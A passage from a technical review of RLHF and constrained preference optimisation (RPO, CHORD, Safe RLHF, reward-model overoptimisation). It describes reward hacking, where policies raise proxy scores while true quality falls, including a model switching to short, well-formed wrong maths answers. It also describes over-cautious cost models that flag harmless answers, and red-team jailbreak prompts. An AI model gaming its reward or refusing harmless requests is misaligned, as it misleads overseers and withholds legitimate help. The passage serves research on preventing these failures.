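The adversarial term reduces to an ordinary imitation loss. Liu and colleagues apply this loss to the chosen answers in the comparison data and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

Their theorem bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of any rival policy. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The theorem requires the true reward to be bounded and to belong to the family of rewards under consideration. The comparisons must also cover the kinds of answer that the rival policy gives, though they needn't cover bad answers. Swapping the order requires the family of rewards to be compact and behave like a convex set. The bound also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where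 $R$ is the largest possible reward. At $R = 5$ this factor is over 22,000, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the bound shrinks with more comparisons than for estimating the size of the shortfall.

A more basic limitation is that the "true reward" in the theorem is whatever generated the comparisons. The method guards against gaps in the data, but not against biased judgments. If judges consistently prefer confident errors to careful answers, those errors are the chosen answers, and the imitation term trains the policy to copy them.

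RPO's measured gains over DPO were modest. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, with $\eta = 0.005$, and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. RPO beat DPO 56% of the time on one model and 54% on the other. Each win rate comes from 150 examples, so chance alone typically moves it by about four percentage points. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 marks out of ten, RPO scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 on the first model and 7.92 to 7.69 on the second. RPO led in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of a real gain. The chosen answers also kept a higher probability under RPO, but the added term raises that probability directly, so this result is weak evidence that the policy exploits its reward less.

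### Demonstrations that train the reward model

The Atari experiments suggested another use for demonstrations, which is to improve the reward itself. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, developed this into a general method. They choose the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model to maximise

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{demo}}(\pi_\phi)+L_{\text{pref}}(r_\phi)$$

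where $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$ under a KL penalty. The first part measures how probable that policy makes the demonstrations, and the second measures how well the reward predicts the comparisons. With $\alpha = 0$, this is the usual sequence of fitting a reward to comparisons and then training a policy on it.

The gradient of the first part raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's current outputs. In principle this counters loopholes, because if the policy starts to produce a strange output often and the reward model overrates it, the next update lowers its reward without new human judgments. The same update also lowers the reward of outputs that are better than the demonstrations, and then only the comparisons can counteract this.

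Li and colleagues explain the benefit of joint training with an example of two equally good actions. Suppose 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, while ten comparisons favour the first by six to four. Training in sequence with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds from the two sources and gives the first action a probability of 60%. Joint training pools the counts and gives it $56/110$, or 51%, which is the better estimate because ten noisy comparisons should not outweigh a hundred demonstrations. Multiplying the odds also exaggerates a preference that both sources share. If both favoured the first action by 60% to 40%, training in sequence would give it 69%, and joint training would give it 60%.

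These calculations assume that demonstrators and judges act on the same reward with the same amount of randomness, and that the goal is to reproduce how often people choose each action. A team that wants its assistant to give the better answer every time may not mind that training in sequence exaggerates the preference.

In three simulated robot tasks, joint training reached much higher rewards than training in sequence. Li and colleagues used 10,000 samples from a highly skilled agent as demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons of low- and medium-quality behaviour, which favours a method that lets demonstrations shape the reward. In the language-model test, they used an existing reward model to pick the 10,000 best answers as demonstrations, then scored the results with the same model. This also favoured joint training, because the demonstrations carried information about which answers that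 model scores highly, and only the joint method was designed to pass that information on to the learned reward.

### Changing the imitation weight during training

Since 2025, researchers have returned to the question that Ibarz and colleagues left open, of whether the imitation weight should fall during training. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, minimise a weighted sum of the GRPO loss and the imitation loss:

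$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{BC}}$$

Most of the rewards in this method, called CHORD, check answers automatically, so the experiments are mainly about exploration and retaining old skills, and much less about exploiting a learned reward. CHORD includes the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning as a special case, in which $\mu$ is first 1 and then 0.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics. The demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1, whose solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for Qwen's. When the team trained on these demonstrations alone, accuracy fell, then rose above its starting level, then slipped again. The researchers attribute the initial fall to the clash between the two models' styles and the later decline to overfitting.

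They lowered the imitation weight $\mu$ in the combined loss from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and compared this with fixed values. A fixed $\mu$ of 0.1 or 0.5 reduced performance, sometimes below that of reinforcement learning alone. A fixed $\mu$ of 0.02 did little harm but brought no significant gain. The decaying weight performed best. A variant called CHORD-φ kept $\mu$ at 0.1 but multiplied each token's imitation loss by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the policy already gives that token. This factor is 0.25 for a token at 50% and about 0.01 for a token at 1% or 99%, so the policy learns mostly from tokens with intermediate probabilities.

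| Training | AMC (mathematics) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Tokens per maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Best imitation run, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| Decaying weight | 60.8 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| Fixed weight with $p(1-p)$ | 62.5 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

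The clearest result is that demonstrations help exploration. All three methods that used them scored roughly twice as high on AIME as reinforcement learning alone. Those three methods differed little on AIME, a 30-problem exam on which 1.6 points is about half a problem. The policy trained with the decaying weight scored lower on MMLU-Pro than reinforcement learning alone, and its answers grew almost as long as the expert's because it learned the expert's habits along with its methods.

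Decaying the imitation weight helped a language model, while removing the imitation term ruined performance on two Atari games, because the tasks differ in whether the policy can find reward without demonstrations. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge that drifts away from the recorded path stops receiving any reward, so it needs the imitation term throughout training. A language model that already solves some of its problems keeps receiving reward after the demonstrations fade, and by then the demonstrations mostly conflict with what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues also lowered the weight $\mu$ only to 0.05, not to zero. They tried lowering it automatically as the average reward rose, which could work but needed heavy tuning.

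One test of CHORD, on medical questions, had no automatically checkable answers. Both versions earned more reward than reinforcement learning alone. But reward hacking would also raise the reward used in training, so we can't tell from this test whether imitation limits reward hacking.

### Old skills and new demonstrations

Whether an imitation term preserves old skills seems to depend on where the imitated outputs come from. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same accuracy on a new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, measured on the new task. After accounting for this divergence, the training algorithm made no difference. A model fine-tuned to imitate the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning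 forgot no more than that model had.

Imitating demonstrations that resemble the policy's own outputs therefore does little damage to its skills, while imitating a foreign style does a lot, which fits the fall in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues saw at the start of imitation. The finding is harder to reconcile with InstructGPT, where a very strong KL penalty failed to restore old skills. One possible explanation is that InstructGPT's policy had already changed during fine-tuning on demonstrations, before the penalty applied. A penalty measured on customers' prompts could pull the policy back on those prompts without repairing the damage elsewhere.

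Reinforcement learning still causes some forgetting, even within the subject being trained. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked success rates on individual test problems and found that models lost the ability to solve some of them and did not recover it. Adding replay, which brings earlier material back into training, reduced these lasting losses in small Llama and Qwen models trained with GRPO on mathematics and coding. An average score can hide such losses because gains on other problems offset them.

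Developers of large open models still appear to use imitation to preserve skills, a practice that InstructGPT introduced. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters whose training ended with a joint reinforcement learning stage. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking*, an account by the software vendor Maxim AI, the developers mixed high-quality supervised data into reinforcement learning to keep the model from getting worse at tasks that reinforcement learning didn't cover. The account doesn't give the weight of this data or compare the results with training that left it out, so it doesn't show how much the data helped.

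## Experiments on penalties with fixed and with adjusted weights

Teams that want to rule out a particular kind of harm usually add a constraint cost and either choose its weight by hand or let training adjust it. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a given limit on the cost is also the best policy for some fixed weight, so in theory the choice should matter little. But the right weight can be hard to find, and the cost itself may be wrong.

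Safe RLHF (2023) is the most useful case to study in detail because it trains on an imitation term, a constraint cost and a preference reward together.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Seventy annotators marked each of its responses as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two as independent.

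Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). A policy trained on the overall preferences with ordinary PPO became noticeably more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF policy.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary preference reward model. The cost model $C$ learns from the harm rankings and from the safe/unsafe marks. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful response, its loss is

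$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, which fixes only differences between scores. The other two parts fix the zero point. They treat each mark as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. If the model gives an unsafe response a cost of 2, its mark adds 0.13 to the loss, and if the model gives it a cost of −1, the mark adds 1.31. The limit on the cost depends on this zero point.

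### One update with all three terms

Dai and colleagues had no access to the original pretraining text, so their imitation term uses the Alpaca examples. They also split the KL penalty in half, subtracting one half from the reward and adding the other to the cost. If we leave out PPO's clipping, each update moves the policy uphill on

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{1+\lambda}\;-\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

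Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.5 each, and at $\lambda = 4$ they are 0.2 and 0.8, so a large multiplier can't make the update excessively large. But the KL and imitation terms keep their full weight, so a rising multiplier also holds the policy closer to the reference policy and the demonstrations, relative to the reward. Going from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 4$ makes the weights of both terms 2.5 times as large relative to the reward's weight.

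The multiplier follows its own rule. With $d$ as the limit on average cost,

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(J_C-d\big)$$

where training estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs. Suppose the limit is −3, the average cost is −1 and $\alpha = 0.04$. A multiplier of 1 then rises to about 1.08 in one update. Because the rule works on the logarithm, the multiplier can never reach zero, unlike the simpler rule described earlier. It also reacts slowly once it is small: from 0.1, the same violation would raise it by less than 1%.

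The researchers ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and used the previous round's policy as the reference policy.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
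| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Imitation coefficient $\gamma$ | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| New red-team prompts | no | yes | yes |

### From 53% harmful responses to 2.45%

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Dai and colleagues also summarise pairwise human judgments as Elo ratings. The final policy scored 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons.

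The fall is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the adjusted multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model by hand (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked to the training set. When one of these prompts asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model refused, then explained which knives and guns would suit the purpose. The evaluation set includes a held-out tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase, so training covered much the same kinds of attack as the test.

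The limit, the imitation coefficient, the reference policy and both learned models also changed between rounds. The same three rounds with a sensible fixed weight might have produced a similar fall, but Dai and colleagues did not run that comparison. They also did not vary $\gamma$ alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the imitation term added.

### Seven fixed weights

The direct test of the multiplier compared it with training on a fixed reward of $r-\nu C$, for $\nu$ = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the policy trained with the adjusted multiplier did better than either.

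That result needs explaining, since a fixed weight should be able to match a limit. The right weight may lie between those tested, either between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. A multiplier that changes during training may also lead the policy through better intermediate stages, which theory about the final optimum does not cover.

The comparison may not be quite fair, because the fixed reward, as Dai and colleagues write it, is not divided by $1+\nu$. At $\nu = 100$ the cost is therefore a hundred times larger, while the KL and imitation terms stay the same. The extreme settings would then have weakened those two terms relative to the cost, as well as changing the balance between reward and cost.

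The use of GPT-4 as judge adds some doubt. In a later study, Chittepu and colleagues asked a related model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for a pair of learned reward and cost models. A judge that partly merges the two qualities will make it harder to measure the trade-off that the weights are supposed to control.

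### Fifty weight settings on a simulated highway

Fixed weights did worse in a wider search. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, trained a car to change lanes on a simulated highway with 20 to 80 other vehicles. At each step the car could stay in its lane, move left or move right, and it earned more reward the closer it came to its desired speed. It also had to change lanes safely, keep right when there was room, and make at most two lane changes in ten seconds.

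One baseline subtracted weighted penalties from the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{speed}}-\lambda_{\text{LC}}\,p_{\text{LC}}-\lambda_{\text{KR}}\,p_{\text{KR}}$$

Here $p_{\text{LC}}$ is 1 for any lane change, and $p_{\text{KR}}$ is the number of lanes between the car and the right-hand edge. A second baseline put weighted penalties for breaking the rules into the loss. The researchers drew 50 random settings of the weights for each baseline and averaged results over ten training runs. Every setting produced either a fast car that broke the comfort and keep-right rules often, or a slow car that broke them rarely. (No car made unsafe lane changes, because a separate check ruled those out for both baselines.)

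Part of the trouble with the first baseline is that its penalties cannot match the actual rules, whatever their weights. Suppose a car's target speed is 30 metres per second but it is stuck at 24. Its reward is 0.8 per two-second step and would be 1.0 if it overtook. With a lane-change penalty of 0.5, the gain from overtaking exceeds the penalty after three steps. But the penalty is the same for a car's first lane change as for its fifth in ten seconds, whereas the rule allows two and forbids the third. The keep-right penalty likewise applies to a car that is overtaking, even when the right lane is full.

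Kalweit and colleagues removed the weights. Their agent learns the value of each action, and it considers only actions that the rules allow when it estimates future reward. An agent that applies the rules only when acting can end up badly placed. For example, one road might lead to a reward of 3 through a forbidden area, with a permitted exit worth 1, while another road is worth 2. An agent that learned values without the rule would head for the 3, find the way closed and settle for 1, whereas an agent that learned with the rule would take the road worth 2. On the highway, the agent that applied the rules only when acting never changed lanes. The agent that also learned with them kept every rule and drove close to its desired speed.

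The paper calls its second baseline a Lagrangian method, but the baseline's weights stayed fixed during training, so the experiment does not compare fixed weights with an adjusted multiplier. The experiment also relies on rules that a program can check before the car acts. No such check exists for most harmful text, so language-model developers usually use a learned cost and a weight instead.

### A weight calculated from a limit

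The method that Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2026, described earlier, falls between fixed and adjusted weights. It ranks a frozen model's responses using a fixed weight $\lambda^*$ derived from a limit on average cost. In tests on Llama and Qwen models with about 3 billion parameters, average cost exceeded the limit when the weight was below $\lambda^*$. Weights above $\lambda^*$ met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

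For the Llama model, $\lambda^*$ was 0.6. According to learned reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, removing the penalty (a weight of 0) made the chosen responses very harmful, while raising the weight to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made the responses only marginally less harmful. GPT-4o-mini's evaluations barely differed between the three weights, which is consistent with its tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness.

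So a single fixed weight can work well if a team can calculate it. The calculation took little compute here because the policy was not being trained. The policy keeps changing during training, so the right weight for one version may be wrong for the next. Safe RLHF, which does train the policy, still had the best trade-off of the methods compared, according to both kinds of judge.

### Very safe answers that offset harmful ones

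Adjusting the multiplier enforces the limit as the team wrote it, and Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a safe answer has a cost of −10 and a harmful one has a cost of 5, so the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero. The multiplier then falls, and training shifts towards helpfulness.

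Their remedy is to charge for unsafe responses only:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This resembles the penalty that Pandit and colleagues use, but the steps come in a different order. Pandit and colleagues average over responses first and then penalize any excess over the limit, which gives a penalty of zero in the example. Peng and colleagues penalize each response first and then average, which gives 2.5. In each batch, their algorithm trains on reward alone for the safe responses and on reward minus weighted cost for the unsafe ones. The weight $\lambda$ starts low and can only rise, up to a cap.

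A rising weight replaces the usual multiplier because the theory behind that multiplier no longer applies. The theory assumes that some policy falls strictly below the limit, but the limit here is zero and the average of $\max(0, C)$ is never negative.

Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The change in helpfulness is the change in the reward model's average score.

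| Policy | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, charge per response | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
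| Llama, charge per response | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama, the Safe RLHF policy has an average cost far below zero, yet the cost model rates 23% of its responses unsafe, because very safe responses offset the unsafe ones in the average. The Alpaca results allow a better comparison of the methods because their average costs are close. There, the share of unsafe responses falls from 9.4% with Safe RLHF to 3.9% with the per-response penalty. Helpfulness also rose with the per-response penalty. One plausible reason is that Safe RLHF keeps rewarding the policy for making safe answers even safer, which may make it needlessly cautious, while the per-response penalty applies only to unsafe answers.

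The same cost model supplied the training signal and the third column of figures, so those figures partly measure how well each policy learned to score well on that model. GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts and rated many more of them unsafe, but it ranked the two methods in the same order. The method doesn't make every response safe, because a KL penalty and a capped weight always leave some probability on unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

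### An average without a guarantee

Even a team that limits only the average cost has to estimate that average from a sample. Training makes the estimate too low, because it selects a policy that did well on the sampled prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step remedy. The first step trains the policy under a pessimistic limit, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the threshold. The second step tests the finished policy on held-out prompts. If the upper end of a confidence interval for its average cost is above the threshold, the procedure returns no policy, and the team can keep its old one.

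Suppose the threshold is zero and the team wants 90% confidence. A policy has an average cost of −0.2 on the held-back prompts, with a standard deviation of 5. The upper bound on its true average cost is about −0.1 with 4,000 prompts, so the policy passes, but about 0.45 with only 100 prompts, so it fails. The theorem behind the test guarantees that the whole procedure returns a policy that breaks the limit at most 10% of the time.

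In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the procedure never returned an unsafe policy. This fits the guarantee, since 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%. The pessimistic limit worked in this setting, but every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches a bad policy.

The researchers also tightened the threshold step by step on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

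| Threshold on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| High-confidence method meets it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each entry comes from a single training run, so the pattern is suggestive at most. It does illustrate that a policy can fail to meet a limit even with a multiplier that is supposed to rise until the policy complies. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new method's responses also beat Safe RLHF's on 100 test prompts, by 55 wins to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness, with ties on the rest.

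The guarantee has two limits. It assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but people trying to get round a safeguard will change their wording. It also covers only the average score from the cost model, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones, and it doesn't correct for the cost model's mistakes. The second limit is more serious than usual here because these researchers dropped the safe/unsafe labels from the cost model's loss and trained it on comparisons alone, so nothing in the loss ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

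### When the cost model is wrong

Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model against human experts. They built their own cost model by fine-tuning the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 responses, each labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. They then used both cost models to score both trained policies' responses to 1,000 prompts.

| Responses from | Cost model | Rated safe | Experts agree |
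|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF policy | New | 786 | 714 |
| New policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| New policy | New | 898 | 842 |

When either model rated a response safe, experts agreed more than 90% of the time. But the older model wrongly flagged more than 600 safe responses from the Safe RLHF policy. Experts confirmed that at least 714 of the policy's responses were safe, and the older model rated only 86 of those safe. It also did badly on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that contain alarming words. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.07 on one policy's responses and 0.32 on the other's. The new model scored 0.91 and 0.96, and human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92.

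These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Dai and colleagues measured 85% to 96% accuracy in their cost models' safe/unsafe judgments, and in the tests by Peng and colleagues a Safe RLHF cost model rated 91% of that policy's responses safe, compared with 9% here. The prompts differed, and Pandit and colleagues deliberately included innocent requests with suspicious wording. Still, the gap is wide enough that the two groups may have interpreted the older model's zero boundary differently.

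When a cost model flags harmless answers, each false alarm counts as a cost, so the policy learns to avoid the topic or word involved. An adjusted multiplier makes this worse because it rises in response to the false alarms.

The two groups also disagree about how to train a cost model. Dai and colleagues tried a plain safety classifier for the cost and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their combination of rankings and marks. Pandit and colleagues use a plain classifier and report better results. This may be because Pandit and colleagues wrote their training examples to separate meaning from vocabulary, which Dai and colleagues did not do.

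Pandit and colleagues trained their policy with the new cost model and their fixed penalty. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, their policy gave 106 safe responses, compared with 22 for the Safe RLHF policy. However, they judged safety with the same cost model they had used to train their policy. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half a win, the judges preferred the new policy 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness.

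This is weak evidence that a fixed weight can be enough, because the cost model and the form of the penalty changed together, and the better cost model could explain the whole gain. The researchers also still had to search for the fixed weight, trying several values and keeping the one that best balanced helpfulness and safety.

### Caps on reward models

The reward can be as faulty as the cost, and a multiplier can help here too if the team uses it to limit the reward score. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies policies trained on several reward models at once, each scoring a different aspect of the text. Each model is a useful guide only up to some score, beyond which a higher score no longer means better text.

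A fixed weight cannot express this, because it rewards every increase in a score at the same rate. Moskovitz and colleagues instead constrain training to keep each reward model's score from exceeding its own threshold. Suppose a reward model for politeness stops being informative at an average score of 3, and its weight in the sum is 1. A constraint with multiplier $\mu$ changes the weight to $1-\mu$. While the average stays below 3, $\mu$ is zero and politeness keeps its full weight. If the average goes above 3, $\mu$ rises and the weight shrinks. Once $\mu$ exceeds 1, the weight is negative and training pushes the score back down. The thresholds therefore determine the weights, so nobody has to tune the weights by hand.

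The hard part is locating the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues found that these depend heavily on how the reward models correlate, so a threshold measured for one reward model alone may be wrong when training on two. Locating them also requires a measure of quality other than the reward models. The researchers propose a method that searches for the thresholds and trains towards them in a single run, so it doesn't need separate training runs to find them.

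In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize caps and KL penalties for keeping the policy close to where it started without taking account of which responses the reward model can judge. They sorted responses by whether each contained any token that would not occur at that point in the reward model's training data. On responses without such tokens, the reward model agreed with a stronger reference model about which of two responses was better 75.9% of the time. On responses with them, agreement fell to 58.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Responses with such tokens also became more common as training went on.

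Their alternative gives the lowest possible value to any token outside the training data and uses the reward model to value all other tokens. The policy can then move any distance from its starting point, provided it stays where the reward model has training examples. This protects against responses that the reward model was not trained to score but, like RPO, does not address bias in the comparisons themselves.

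## Experiments in which the trained score rises and the intended one falls

To see a policy over-optimise a learned reward, researchers need a second score that they trust more than the one used in training. People could supply it, but a whole training curve requires a great many judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people.

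### One learned reward

The stand-in, called the "gold" model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against one of the small models, the proxy, and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

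They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the methods, and the initial policy scores zero. Both curves rise and then fall. According to the formulas, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$ and loses its whole gain by four times the KL divergence of the peak. PPO peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses its gain by about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

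Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 6. It then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 answers, a divergence of about 10. The PPO formula has weaker support, and it can't be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models mainly lowered $b$ under PPO, so the gold score peaked higher and fell later. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Extra passes over the same data made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

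Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers that differ from those the proxy learned from, as in the theory of Laidlaw and colleagues. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would keep rising, by half as much as the proxy.

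In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would have. A well-chosen penalty can therefore keep a policy near the peak gold score, but it didn't raise that peak here. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

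Fresh labels should help more. If a team covers the same distance in $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$, assuming $a$ and $b$ stay the same across rounds. The Atari results with a frozen reward model also suggest that fresh labels help, though those experiments didn't test this prediction.

The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge", from ten candidates. From 30,000, it picked an explanation of potholes, and the gold model scored that answer higher than the sponge (0.55 against 0.48). The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a larger one, so it can't detect mistakes they share.

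### Later measurements and remedies

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO and used GPT-4's judgments as the more trusted score. The PPO formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove the fall.

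Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well for that proxy.

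Their theory, which assumes normally distributed gold rewards, also puts a ceiling on the gain:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy can't raise the limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit on the gain by just 37%. Postponing over-optimisation therefore takes many more labels. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

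Another remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and training uses a cautious combination, such as the lowest score. The policy then benefits from one model's error only if the others make it too. Researchers who tried this in Gao and colleagues' set-up, including with a quarter of the labels wrong, found less over-optimisation. But the models in an ensemble tend to share systematic errors, so, as Li and colleagues note in their review of this work, ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Li and colleagues also list proposals from 2026 that constrain the direction of the policy's updates or search for exploits during training. The 2025 method described earlier, which restricts the policy to tokens found in the reward model's training data, targets the unfamiliar answers that Gao and colleagues blamed for the fall.

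### Three sound rewards added together

In the next case, no single reward was at fault, so a better reward model would not have helped. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, using three equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The format reward was 1 for a response consisting of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

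Between steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score for format and length must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, because the policy had switched to short, well-formed but wrong answers.

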